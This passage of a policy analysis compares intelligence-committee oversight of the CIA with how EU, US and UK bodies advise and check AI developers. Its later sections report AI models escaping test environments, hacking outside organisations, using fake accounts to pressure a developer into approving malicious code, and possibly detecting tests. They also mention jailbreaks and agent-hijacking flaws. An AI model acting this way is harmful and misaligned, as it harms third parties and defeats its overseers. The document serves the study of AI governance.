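The Senate study of 2014 suggests that briefings do not reliably keep legislators silent. The committee voted 14 to 1 to begin it in March 2009, according to the dissent by Chambliss, Burr and colleagues in *Minority Views*. A small group of staff spent almost four years working through more than six million pages of CIA documents. They wrote a report of more than 6,700 pages, and the Senate has published a summary and a list of findings. The committee concluded that the CIA's interrogation techniques did not work, that the interrogations were far worse than the agency had claimed, and that the agency had actively avoided or impeded oversight by Congress.

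In its June 2013 reply, the CIA accepted that it had been unprepared and had managed the programme badly. It denied deliberately misleading Congress and said the White House had decided who could attend the early briefings. The six Republicans who signed the dissent attacked the study's methods and most of its main findings. MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014) reports that they cited John Brennan, who had called the study a "prosecutor's brief" shortly before becoming CIA director.

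Their best point was that the committee's staff had interviewed no CIA officials for the study. The Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation into the interrogations, and the CIA would not compel employees in legal jeopardy to testify. The staff used earlier interviews by the CIA's inspector general and its oral history programme instead. Documents are good evidence that a briefing contradicted the agency's own cables, but weaker evidence that the briefer knew it was false.

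The committee also had to work on the CIA's premises, using a computer network the agency ran. In January 2014, agency employees searched the committee's side of the network because they suspected that Senate staff had obtained an internal CIA review they weren't meant to see. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014) found that two lawyers and three computer specialists had improperly gained access to the committee's files or caused others to do so. Security staff had also read some of the committee's emails, and the CIA had reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department for a possible crime, based on inaccurate information.

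Brennan had defended the agency for months, but PBS's *Senate demands public accounting from John Brennan over CIA spying* (2014) reported that his position "quickly collapsed" when the findings came out. The Justice Department declined to prosecute anyone. In the CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2014), a review board that Brennan appointed recommended no punishment for the five employees, partly because the CIA and the committee had never clearly agreed on the rules for the network.

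The study shows that a committee can severely criticise a programme its leaders have known about for years. It is weaker evidence that the people who attended the early briefings stayed independent. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee during the study, had been a member since 2001 but was not one of the leaders the CIA briefed before 2006. Rockefeller was one of those leaders and strongly supported the study, but he had already tried to investigate the programme, and the CIA had refused to give the committee documents. He resembled a supervisor in the hiring research whose preferred candidate was not chosen.

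Party also mattered. The study began with support from both parties, but the final vote in 2012 was 9 to 6, with only one Republican in favour. President Obama had already banned the techniques when the study began.

In an earlier case, legislators tried to restrict a programme while it was running. About a year after the full committees were finally briefed, members negotiating an intelligence bill voted to limit the CIA to the interrogation methods in the army's manual. Both chambers passed the bill, but Bush vetoed it in March 2008. Briefing more members may have increased resistance, though the Democrats had also won control of Congress in the meantime.

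Some evidence suggests that Congress can restrain secret operations before they happen. *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress* combines statistics on covert attempts at regime change during the Cold War with case studies, including Chile, Angola and Afghanistan. It finds that presidents were more constrained when Congress paid more attention to covert action, whatever the formal rules were. But the paper measures attention partly by what members said in the Congressional Record, which is public. Presidents may worry less about objections that a senator can raise only in a classified briefing.

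Private objections sometimes work. Time magazine reported in 2004 that the Bush administration had scaled back a secret plan to help favoured candidates in Iraq's election after Pelosi and others protested. The journalist Seymour Hersh later reported that the administration went ahead by other means. Successful objections usually stay secret, so the public record probably makes advance briefings look less useful than they are.

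### Patrols, alarms and voters

Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that legislators can oversee agencies in two ways. On "police patrol", they check a sample of an agency's work for problems. With "fire alarms", they give citizens and interest groups the means to spot problems and complain, then respond when somebody does. McCubbins and Schwartz thought that Congress sensibly preferred alarms, because legislators on patrol spend time on programmes that nobody minds, whereas they learn from complaints which problems voters want fixed.

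Alarms about intelligence programmes are rare because few outsiders can see the problems. Johnson estimated that from 1975 to 2003 the intelligence committees spent about three years responding to alarms, such as newspaper exposés and the attacks of 2001, and the other twenty-five on routine oversight. That oversight depended heavily on a few energetic members, and their effort was not always enough. In the Iran affair of 1986, two diligent overseers believed White House staff who assured them that no secret operation existed. Johnson advises legislators to put officials under oath, and to double-check the rumours even then.

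Johnson (2008), in *The Church Committee Investigation of 1975 and the Evolution of Modern Intelligence*, sorts legislators who oversee intelligence agencies into "ostriches", who would rather not know what the agencies do, "cheerleaders", who promote them, "lemon-suckers", who find fault with everything they do, and "guardians", who balance support with criticism. Most have been cheerleaders, but legislators can change roles, and some have done so because of personal slights. Senator Richard Shelby became a much tougher overseer after the CIA's director failed to invite him to a ceremony naming the agency's headquarters. His case suggests that contact with an agency doesn't always make legislators more sympathetic to it, though a personal slight is a poor basis for accountability.

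In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, Zegart puts more of the blame on voters' priorities. A senator from Iowa learns about farming because farmers vote and will explain their business for free. Studying spy satellites doesn't win elections, and members can't tell voters what they have learned. Of the 535 members of Congress elected in 2008, only two had ever worked for an intelligence agency. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. Zegart acknowledges that hearings are a crude measure, because a phone call from a well-informed staff member can do more than a hearing and isn't counted in the data.

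Congress has also limited how long members can serve on the intelligence committees. Many people think the limits were meant to stop the agencies from winning members over, much as regulators rotate inspectors. Zegart doubts this, because Congress never applied them to the armed services committees, which face the same danger. She thinks members wanted to move on to committees that would help them win votes. The limits made it harder for members to build expertise. Graham reckoned that learning the basics took half of a senator's eight-year term on the committee. Only 15% of the Senate intelligence committee's members between 1975 and 2008 had served ten years or more, half the share on the Armed Services Committee. The Senate abolished its limit in the mid-2000s.

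Zegart also considers what would happen if the agencies told Congress everything at once. She thinks oversight would hardly improve, because the value of a briefing depends on the questions people ask in it. Her argument is too strong for the interrogation programme, where the CIA refused to answer some good questions. But it suggests that letting Rockefeller bring a lawyer and an engineer would have helped more than inviting four more party leaders.

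### Before an operation or after it

Other democracies involve overseers at different stages. Comparative studies of intelligence oversight, such as Hans Born and Ian Leigh's *Making Intelligence Accountable* (2005), weigh the chance to prevent abuse against the danger that overseers who know too much in advance will find it hard to criticise later.

| Overseer | Hears about operations beforehand? | Can stop them? | Reviews them afterwards? |
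|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence committees | Covert action, normally | No, though Congress can cut funding | Yes |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Only if the government or an agency chooses | No | Yes, within limits |
| Norway's oversight committee | Not normally | No | Yes |
| Germany's G10 Commission | Individual surveillance orders, except in emergencies | Yes | Yes, including how agencies use the data |
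| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Surveillance warrants, except in emergencies | Yes | Yes, through inspections |

Norway has the clearest rule against overseers advising the services they review. Its law bars the intelligence services from consulting the oversight committee, so an official can't defend an operation by saying that the committee had advised on it. The law also says that the committee should normally review matters afterwards, though it can still inspect current cases.

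Parliament appoints the nine members of Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee from MPs and peers nominated by the prime minister. Under a 2013 law, the committee can examine a past operation if it and the prime minister agree that the matter is of significant national interest and not part of an ongoing operation. Otherwise it needs a request from the prime minister or information that an agency volunteers. Members seldom hear about an operation in time to stop it, so they rarely have to explain why they failed to do so.

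But reviewing operations afterwards did not make the committee a reliable judge. In 2007 it reported no evidence that British agencies had been complicit in "extraordinary rendition", the transfer of detainees outside the law to places where they risked torture. In a much harsher 2018 report on the years after 2001, it found 232 cases in which British personnel had supplied questions or intelligence to allies after they knew or suspected that a detainee was being mistreated, and 28 in which the agencies had suggested, planned or agreed to rendition operations. By then the committee had stronger legal powers to obtain documents and had reviewed about 40,000, but it ended the inquiry early because the government would not let it question the officers it wanted to hear from.

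The American and British committees both produced their toughest reports about a decade late, after their staff had read the agencies' documents, although only one committee's leaders had known about the programme early. Two cases can't settle the matter, but they suggest that access to documents affects the quality of a later judgement more than the timing of the first briefing does.

Unlike the Gang of Eight, the last two overseers in the table have the power to refuse. In Britain, a senior judge must approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants after a minister has signed them. An agency that cites the judge's approval is therefore citing a decision by someone who could have said no. But the commissioner's office that approves the warrants also inspects how the agencies use their powers, and some critics of the law complained that it would be checking its own decisions.

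### How far AI developers resemble the CIA

An evaluator that sees an unreleased AI model under a confidentiality agreement is in a position somewhat like Rockefeller's. The developer decides which documents the evaluator can read and how many days it has, and the evaluator may not be free to ask other experts about its findings. If the evaluator works on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to watch it work. A company can also mention in its release documents that outsiders tested the model, and many readers will assume the outsiders approved of it. The risk is greatest when the results stay secret, as they often do when the US government tests models for developers.

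But an AI evaluator can usually run its own experiments, which no senator could do. Rockefeller had to rely on officials to describe the surveillance, whereas an evaluator with access to a model can try to make it misbehave. Evaluators also tend to have the technical training that Rockefeller wanted from an independent adviser. These advantages shrink if the developer shares only a summary of its own tests.

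Fire alarms work much better for AI models once they are on sale. War on the Rocks points out that watchdog groups, journalists and private citizens help most congressional committees with their work, while the intelligence committees are the last line of defence. A released model has many users who can find and publicise its faults. A model that a company uses only internally is closer to a secret programme, because only employees are likely to raise an alarm. Some harms would also come too quickly for an alarm to help much, which is a reason to involve overseers before release despite the risks.

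Congress also has more power over the CIA than a private evaluator has over a developer. It can subpoena the agency, cut its budget and rewrite the laws that govern it, even if a single briefed member can do little. An evaluator has no such powers, and a developer that dislikes its conclusions may not invite it back. But the senators were bound by state secrecy, while an evaluator is usually bound by contract. It can negotiate the right to publish its objections before it agrees to examine the model, and decline the work if the developer refuses.

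## How does the European Union combine advice and enforcement for AI developers?

The European Commission oversees general-purpose AI models under the AI Act through its AI Office. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order changes and fine the developer, powers the Gang of Eight never had over the CIA. But it could use these powers only after a year of advising the same companies. The AI Office also organised the writing of the code of practice that most leading developers follow.

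### Who wrote the code

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning those serious enough to affect the whole EU. It leaves most of the details of how to do this to a code of practice. In 2024 the AI Office chose 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, to write the code. One of the vice-chairs was Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote *From Principles to Rules*. The process had nearly 1,000 participants, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025).

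Developers had better access than most other participants, because the Commission invited them to separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, complained about this in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025). They said that civil society groups in the large online meetings could do little more than vote for the questions they wanted answered.

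The developers had bargaining power because they knew the most about their models and because each could threaten not to sign the voluntary code, which would have achieved little without signatories. The Commission had some leverage too, because the AI Act allowed it to write common rules itself if the code failed.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from March 2025, had two commitments for all developers and 16 more for those whose models posed systemic risks. The drafters admitted that it still lacked the clarity they wanted. The final code has 12 commitments, but the drafters merged some of the earlier ones, so the drop from 18 doesn't show whether the code became weaker.

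The third draft caused more argument by making it optional for developers to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. Some members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested, and Reporters Without Borders left the process. The final code requires developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

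Industry complained that the code demanded too much. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The workshops are good evidence of unequal access. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, a critic alleging capture would have to defend a stricter version of some clause and show that companies' lobbying had weakened the clause. Meta's refusal suggests that the biggest companies did not get everything they wanted, but companies also complain about rules they have already softened.

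An advantage of using outside authors is that the officials who must enforce the code did not write it. But the AI Office chose those authors, and the Commission and a board of national representatives later confirmed that the code was adequate. The AI Office must also review the code at least every two years. If the code proves too weak, the Commission will have to admit that it approved a weak code.

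### What a signature changes

Developers can comply with the Act without signing the code, but signing is meant to make compliance easier. The table shows the main differences, based on the European Commission's published answers to common questions.

| | Developer that signs | Developer that doesn't sign |
|---|---|---|
| How it shows that it complies | By following the code | By other adequate means, for instance with an analysis of how its measures differ from the code |
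| What the Commission mainly checks | Whether it follows the code | Whether its own measures satisfy the Act |
| Requests for information and access to models | Probably fewer | Possibly more, throughout the model's life |
| Can it change its mind? | Yes, it can withdraw at any time | Yes, it can sign at any time |

A developer that signs the code can still be fined for breaking the Act. Following an official European technical standard gives a company a legal presumption that it complies with the Act, but following the code does not. To fine a company, the Commission has to show that it broke the Act or obstructed an investigation. Breaking a promise in the code isn't enough by itself, though it may be good evidence that the company broke the Act.

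The maximum fine for a model developer is 3% of its worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Act requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets the fine. This should help a developer that made an honest effort to follow the code, but it probably won't do much for one that signed the code and then ignored it.

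The Commission's promise to focus on whether signatories follow the code could make it easier to avoid asking whether their criteria for acceptable risk are adequate. The code lets developers set these criteria themselves, as long as they justify them. In the invented case of the 30% threshold, the developer could show that it had set a threshold, given its reasons and kept to it when a model scored 28%. An official who checked only for those steps might stop there. But the code also requires the criteria to be appropriate, so the AI Office could still ask whether 30% was safe. Asking would be awkward if the office's own staff had discussed the figure with the developer before the model's release.

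### A year of informal help

The code came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and about three weeks before the first obligations took effect. Few companies could have put all of it into practice in that time. The European Commission said that if signatories fell short at first, the AI Office would assume good faith and help them comply. In its answers about the guidelines for developers, the Commission also said the AI Office would work closely with signatories so that their models could reach the EU market "without delay".

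Developers also want to reach the market without delay. An adviser can reasonably share that goal, but an official who has spent months helping a company release a model on time may be reluctant to conclude that it should not have been released. FDA reviewers who help plan a trial face a similar conflict.

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, described the AI Office's approach in this period as "very cooperative". His clients benefited from that approach, but few people outside the companies and the AI Office saw it firsthand.

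Outsiders can't tell how much the AI Office influenced any particular risk framework. According to the European Commission, signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office through a confidential platform. The code gives them five working days after adopting a framework to provide an unredacted copy, so any advice on a draft comes earlier and informally. Under the code, the public may get only a summary of the finished framework. Secrecy is sensible for details that could help someone steal a model or build a weapon, but it also hides whether the AI Office asked for a stricter threshold and whether the company refused.

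The Commission also publishes some of its guidance. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report it published in October 2026, interprets the part of the code about who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The code separates the jobs of overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it was done properly. The report sets priorities for each measure and gives a detailed checklist for dividing these jobs. Unlike private advice to one company, the published report can be used by any developer, and critics can point out mistakes before the AI Office relies on it in a dispute.

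### Meetings with the companies that signed

Since January 2026, companies that signed the code have also met in a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. The taskforce is meant to help them apply the code consistently. The Commission publishes the taskforce's rules of procedure and a list of its members.

In March 2026 the Taskforce discussed risk forecasts and manipulation scenarios. Under the code, developers estimate when their models might reach more dangerous levels of capability and write scenarios for how systemic risks could cause harm. Sharing good scenarios could help a small company that has never studied manipulation. But it could also lead every company to study the same few scenarios and overlook the same others, just as people shown an incomplete diagram of car faults overlooked the missing ones. If the AI Office helped choose the scenarios, it might overlook the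 same ones as the companies.

At the fourth meeting, on 17 July, the AI Office explained how developers could learn about risks by analysing the way people use a model after its release. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the office also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which describe when a developer might go ahead with more capable models because competitors are already releasing potentially unsafe ones. The AI Office said that developers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

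This advice covered one of the most important parts of a risk framework, and it came two weeks before the AI Office could enforce the Act. Suppose the hypothetical developer's framework has a clause that suspends the 30% threshold if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model. A competitor releases a model that scores 45%, and the developer responds with one that scores 40%. The AI Office would then have to decide whether the circumstances were exceptional and the safeguards appropriate.

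The developer could not claim that the AI Office had approved its decision, because EU law protects precise assurances and this advice was far too general. But the AI Office could hardly argue that such clauses are always unacceptable, since it told a room full of companies in July that they could sometimes use them. If it had said nothing, it would be freer to condemn the clause, though developers would have had less reason to use such clauses sparingly.

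CADE's account gives the AI Office's position but doesn't name any company or describe how members responded. Readers therefore can't tell whether anyone asked for looser wording or whether the AI Office started with a stricter view. Only companies that have signed the code can join, so civil society groups are not members. They do have seats on the AI Act's Advisory Forum. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, one of the Forum's co-chairs represents commercial views and the other non-commercial ones. In November the AI Office updated the Forum on its enforcement work and asked for its views on AI companions or AI agents. This arrangement falls short of tripartism because civil society groups are still absent when the AI Office and the companies discuss a clause.

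### From advice to formal demands

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, each titled "Simple request for information". Companies must answer these requests. If a company doesn't, the Commission can repeat the request and then impose a fine.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, described the requests in an interview with Euractiv for *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. It also asked how they deal with safety recommendations from outsiders, which might have been an uncomfortable question for a developer that had ignored the AI Office's own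 advice.

Virkkunen said that the Commission had not sent this request to every developer because it had already been in "very close dialogue" with some of them. This is the most direct public evidence that informal contact affected enforcement. The Commission may already have had the answers it needed from those developers. But a formal request creates a record, and a company can be fined for giving a misleading answer to it. A company that answers informally takes less risk, and a later investigator may struggle to find out what it said.

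The Commission also informally asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen said it had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. This is close to the escalation that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend.

Two sets of incidents that summer put more pressure on the AI Office. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that he also raised the possibility of withdrawing or recalling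 a model in extreme cases. He added that the Commission was in close contact with both companies.

The friendlier talks continued. Five days later, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would invite the main developers to discuss how the EU could support the industry's efforts "to pace the frontier", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026).

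OpenAI and Anthropic had both given the AI Office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests in October. In November it sent further questions about every case in which a model had broken out of its test environment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

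Bloomberg reported that Commission officials are preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced any fine, or any finding against a developer's risk framework.

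A year of advising did not stop the AI Office from making formal demands of two companies that had signed the code and cooperated with it. That counts against the strongest fear about early advice, that a regulator will become too friendly to use its powers at all. But the incidents were already public, so ignoring them would have looked absurd, and asking a company what happened doesn't require the AI Office to admit a mistake of its own. The office would face a much harder test if it had to announce that a framework was inadequate after its own staff had read a draft and raised no objection.

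Even a finding like that could have other explanations. The AI Office might be harsh on one framework because politicians wanted action, or lenient on another because advice from its staff had improved that framework. To separate these effects, researchers would need to know which clauses the AI Office had commented on, and only the companies and the AI Office could tell them.

Before fining a company, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and let it reply. In its reply, the company could present its notes of the informal talks, including any precise assurance from an official. The Commission would therefore want good records too, if only to show that no official had given such an assurance.

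The Act also lets the Commission and a developer negotiate an end to a case. Before ordering a developer to reduce a systemic risk, the AI Office can start a "structured dialogue". If the developer offers measures to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there is no reason for further action. In the invented case, the developer might offer to lower its threshold from 30% to 20%. The Commission would again have helped to set the number, this time through a formal decision that the developer had to obey.

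### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Lawyers have questioned whether the Commission can act on the summer's incidents. The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and both sets of incidents happened during tests.

The Commission's best answer is that the Act requires developers to assess risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Virkkunen has said that the existing rules are adequate to handle rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

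Much could depend on which models escaped. If a company was testing a version it already sold in Europe, it would struggle to argue that the test took place before the model went on the market. If the model was unreleased, the company would have a stronger case, although the Commission could still ask whether models already on sale had the same weakness. Cornelißen noted that the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU. The Act's exemption for testing before a model goes on the market does not cover tests "in real world conditions", but the Act defines these as planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, which does not fit an accidental escape well.

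The code may cover more than the Act, since signatories such as OpenAI and Anthropic promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during its development. But if a court decided that the Act did not cover the tests, the Commission could not fine signatories just for breaking the code.

Earlier advice could also matter. If AI Office staff had told a developer to include internal tests in its risk assessment, the developer could hardly claim surprise. If they had told it that such tests fell outside the Act, it would have a better argument against a large fine, though the principle of legitimate expectations would probably not protect it. A ruling that the Act doesn't cover internal tests would leave the AI Office dependent on voluntary cooperation where outsiders are least likely to notice a problem.

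### The scientific panel and the separation of staff

The AI Act's scientific panel advises the AI Office, and its members did not take part in most of the informal year. The Commission appointed them in June 2026, in a personal capacity, and the Act requires them to be independent of AI developers. They can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model they consider dangerous. The Commission can then classify the model as a systemic risk, which brings stricter obligations, but it doesn't have to act.

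The panel has already taken part in enforcement. After a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October, it contributed questions to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. This is a useful check because newcomers may ask about things the staff no longer notice. Members can also suggest topics for the panel's future work, whereas FDA officials write the questions for their advisory committees.

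But the panel can't demand documents directly from a developer. It has to ask the Commission, which may refuse. Its members also have their own opinions. The vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society, one of the groups behind an open letter calling for full enforcement, up to fines and the removal of models from the market. That is no reason to exclude someone with relevant expertise, and it may balance the influence of officials who have grown close to the companies. Another point in the letter applies to every part of this system: the strictest obligations rest largely on what developers say about themselves, so the EU needs to be able to check claims such as test results.

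Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also launched three tools to gather information: one for complaints, one for whistleblowers and a reporting channel for companies that build products on other developers' models. These are fire alarms in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, and the whistleblower tool may matter most for models that a company uses only internally.

None of this separates the officials who advise developers from those who judge them. The Commission expected developers to collaborate with the AI Office's "technical staff", and the same office sends the formal requests. Its announcements about the code, the panel and the requests don't mention any rule preventing officials who comment on a company's framework from later assessing it. The European Ombudsman asked the EU's medicines agency for that kind of separation in 2019. The AI Office may have made such arrangements internally,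 but a company's critics can't rely on them without knowing they exist.

The AI Office is more explicit about the independence of outside evaluators. It is developing a system to score them on their qualifications and independence, and in July 2026 it discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations. Evaluators should be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence", according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. An evaluator who had helped write a developer's framework without pay might meet that requirement and still have a reason to defend the framework. The AI Office chose the 19 organisations partly for their experience of evaluating models, so some of them were probably commenting on standards it will later use to score them.

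## Who advises and who checks AI developers in the United States and Britain?

In the United States and Britain, several bodies share the work of advising AI developers and enforcing the law, while in the EU the AI Office does both. The American and British bodies that know the models best usually can't impose penalties.

| Overseer | Advises developers? | Tests models? | Publishes what it finds? | Can it enforce anything? |
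|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Yes | Yes, if the company agrees | Sometimes | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Yes, if the company agrees | Often | No |
| US Commerce Department, through export controls | Through CAISI | Through CAISI | Little | Yes, by restricting access to a model |
| California and New York | No | No | Yearly reports, from 2027 at the earliest | Yes, by suing for fines |
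| METR and other private evaluators | Yes | Yes, if the company agrees | Usually, after the company's redactions | No |

### Institutes that test what they helped to fix

The American and British governments founded AI safety institutes in November 2023 and renamed them in 2025. The American one, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The British one is part of the government's science department. Neither is a regulator, and they see unreleased models because developers let them. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. In return, the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

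Testing a model and advising its developer have often been the same activity. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent the company more than a dozen reports on ways round its protections against biological misuse. Anthropic reported similar help from both institutes, including a finding that led it to restructure the filters that block dangerous requests.

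When the institutes test the next version, they are partly checking their own advice. But testers get credit for breaking into a system, even one they helped to secure a year earlier, so they have less reason than most advisers to be lenient. The British institute doesn't seem to have become lenient. It received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak (a way round a model's protections that works on almost any request) and published the result, as the law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) reports in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*.

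The institute has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. During one of the institute's evaluations, the model Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both sides found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected the test.

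Another tester can check whether a jailbreak works. The institute does not certify models as safe, so it can usually avoid the harder question of whether a developer accepts too much risk.

Companies can also limit what the institutes see. Outsiders get access at a company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, whose authors include former AI chiefs from the National Security Agency and CAISI's parent institute. The public learned about the flaws of 2025 mainly from OpenAI and Anthropic, which described them after fixing them. That same month CAISI published a long and critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose cooperation it didn't need because anyone could download the models. An institute that hopes to see a company's next model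 has reason to be careful about what it publishes on the last one, though American rivalry with China could also explain the difference in treatment.

### Voluntary access, with export controls behind it

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order calling for a "voluntary framework", under which developers would let the government see their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice.

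This is an odd kind of licensing because nobody outside the government and the companies knows the standard. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. There are good reasons to keep dangerous test results secret, but much weaker ones to hide who decides and on what grounds.

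In the hypothetical case, officials could have allowed the model to go ahead without saying whether they thought the 30% threshold was sound. When the model then caused serious harm, outsiders would have had no record to check that decision against.

The June episode is evidence against a simple story of capture, because an agency under the industry's control would be unlikely to pull a leading company's best models. But a government that doesn't publish its reasons can also punish critics and reward friends. Anthropic had clashed with the Department of War, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts that dispute among the stands that have hurt the company. Outsiders can't tell whether the dispute influenced the Commerce Department's decision.

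The department's two roles may also make CAISI's work harder. A developer that shows CAISI an alarming result is showing it to the department that can take the model off the market. This gives the developer a reason to make its models safer, but also to tell CAISI less.

On 29 September the White House added an industry pledge, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", signed by leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Its four voluntary steps include strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms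 have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He also expected the companies to be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

An auditor can tell a board whether its company's controls work as designed, but the companies have no common standard for judging whether those controls are good enough. A company that ignores its auditor breaks only a moral promise. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), a White House official explained the preference for self-policing by saying that the companies had the most expertise and that "these people are not 12-year-olds". The accord suggests that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time, in which case Congress would start from a text the companies agreed to.

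### State laws that hold companies to their own promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. The main ones apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a risk framework, follow it and review it every year, and must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

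Nobody has to approve a framework before it takes effect. The law requires a developer to explain how it sets its thresholds, but doesn't say where they should be. In the hypothetical case, the developer would comply by publishing its 30% threshold and keeping to it. It could later raise the threshold to 50% if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California's attorney general would be unusually independent, having never commented on a draft, but could assess little beyond whether the developer did what it said it would do.

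The law also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less, because the state can enforce every promise in its framework. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complained that Anthropic had written a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, with nothing binding on models it uses only internally. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended the document as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. These positions are compatible, since a company may want strict rules for the whole industry but avoid commitments that bind only itself.

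The fines are much smaller than the EU's. For a company with $20 billion in yearly sales, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, whereas the AI Act allows fines of up to 3%. Such a company may worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will assess developers and report each year. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that clause was dropped in negotiations with the governor. To apply it, the state would have had to decide how much risk was too much, regardless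 of what the developer's own framework allowed.

### Can METR judge severely?

METR is the best available test of whether an early adviser to AI developers can later judge them severely. In 2023, when it was called ARC Evals, it proposed the kind of policy that Anthropic then adopted, and it now reviews Anthropic's claims about risk. Beth Barnes, who founded the group, also co-wrote its October 2026 review.

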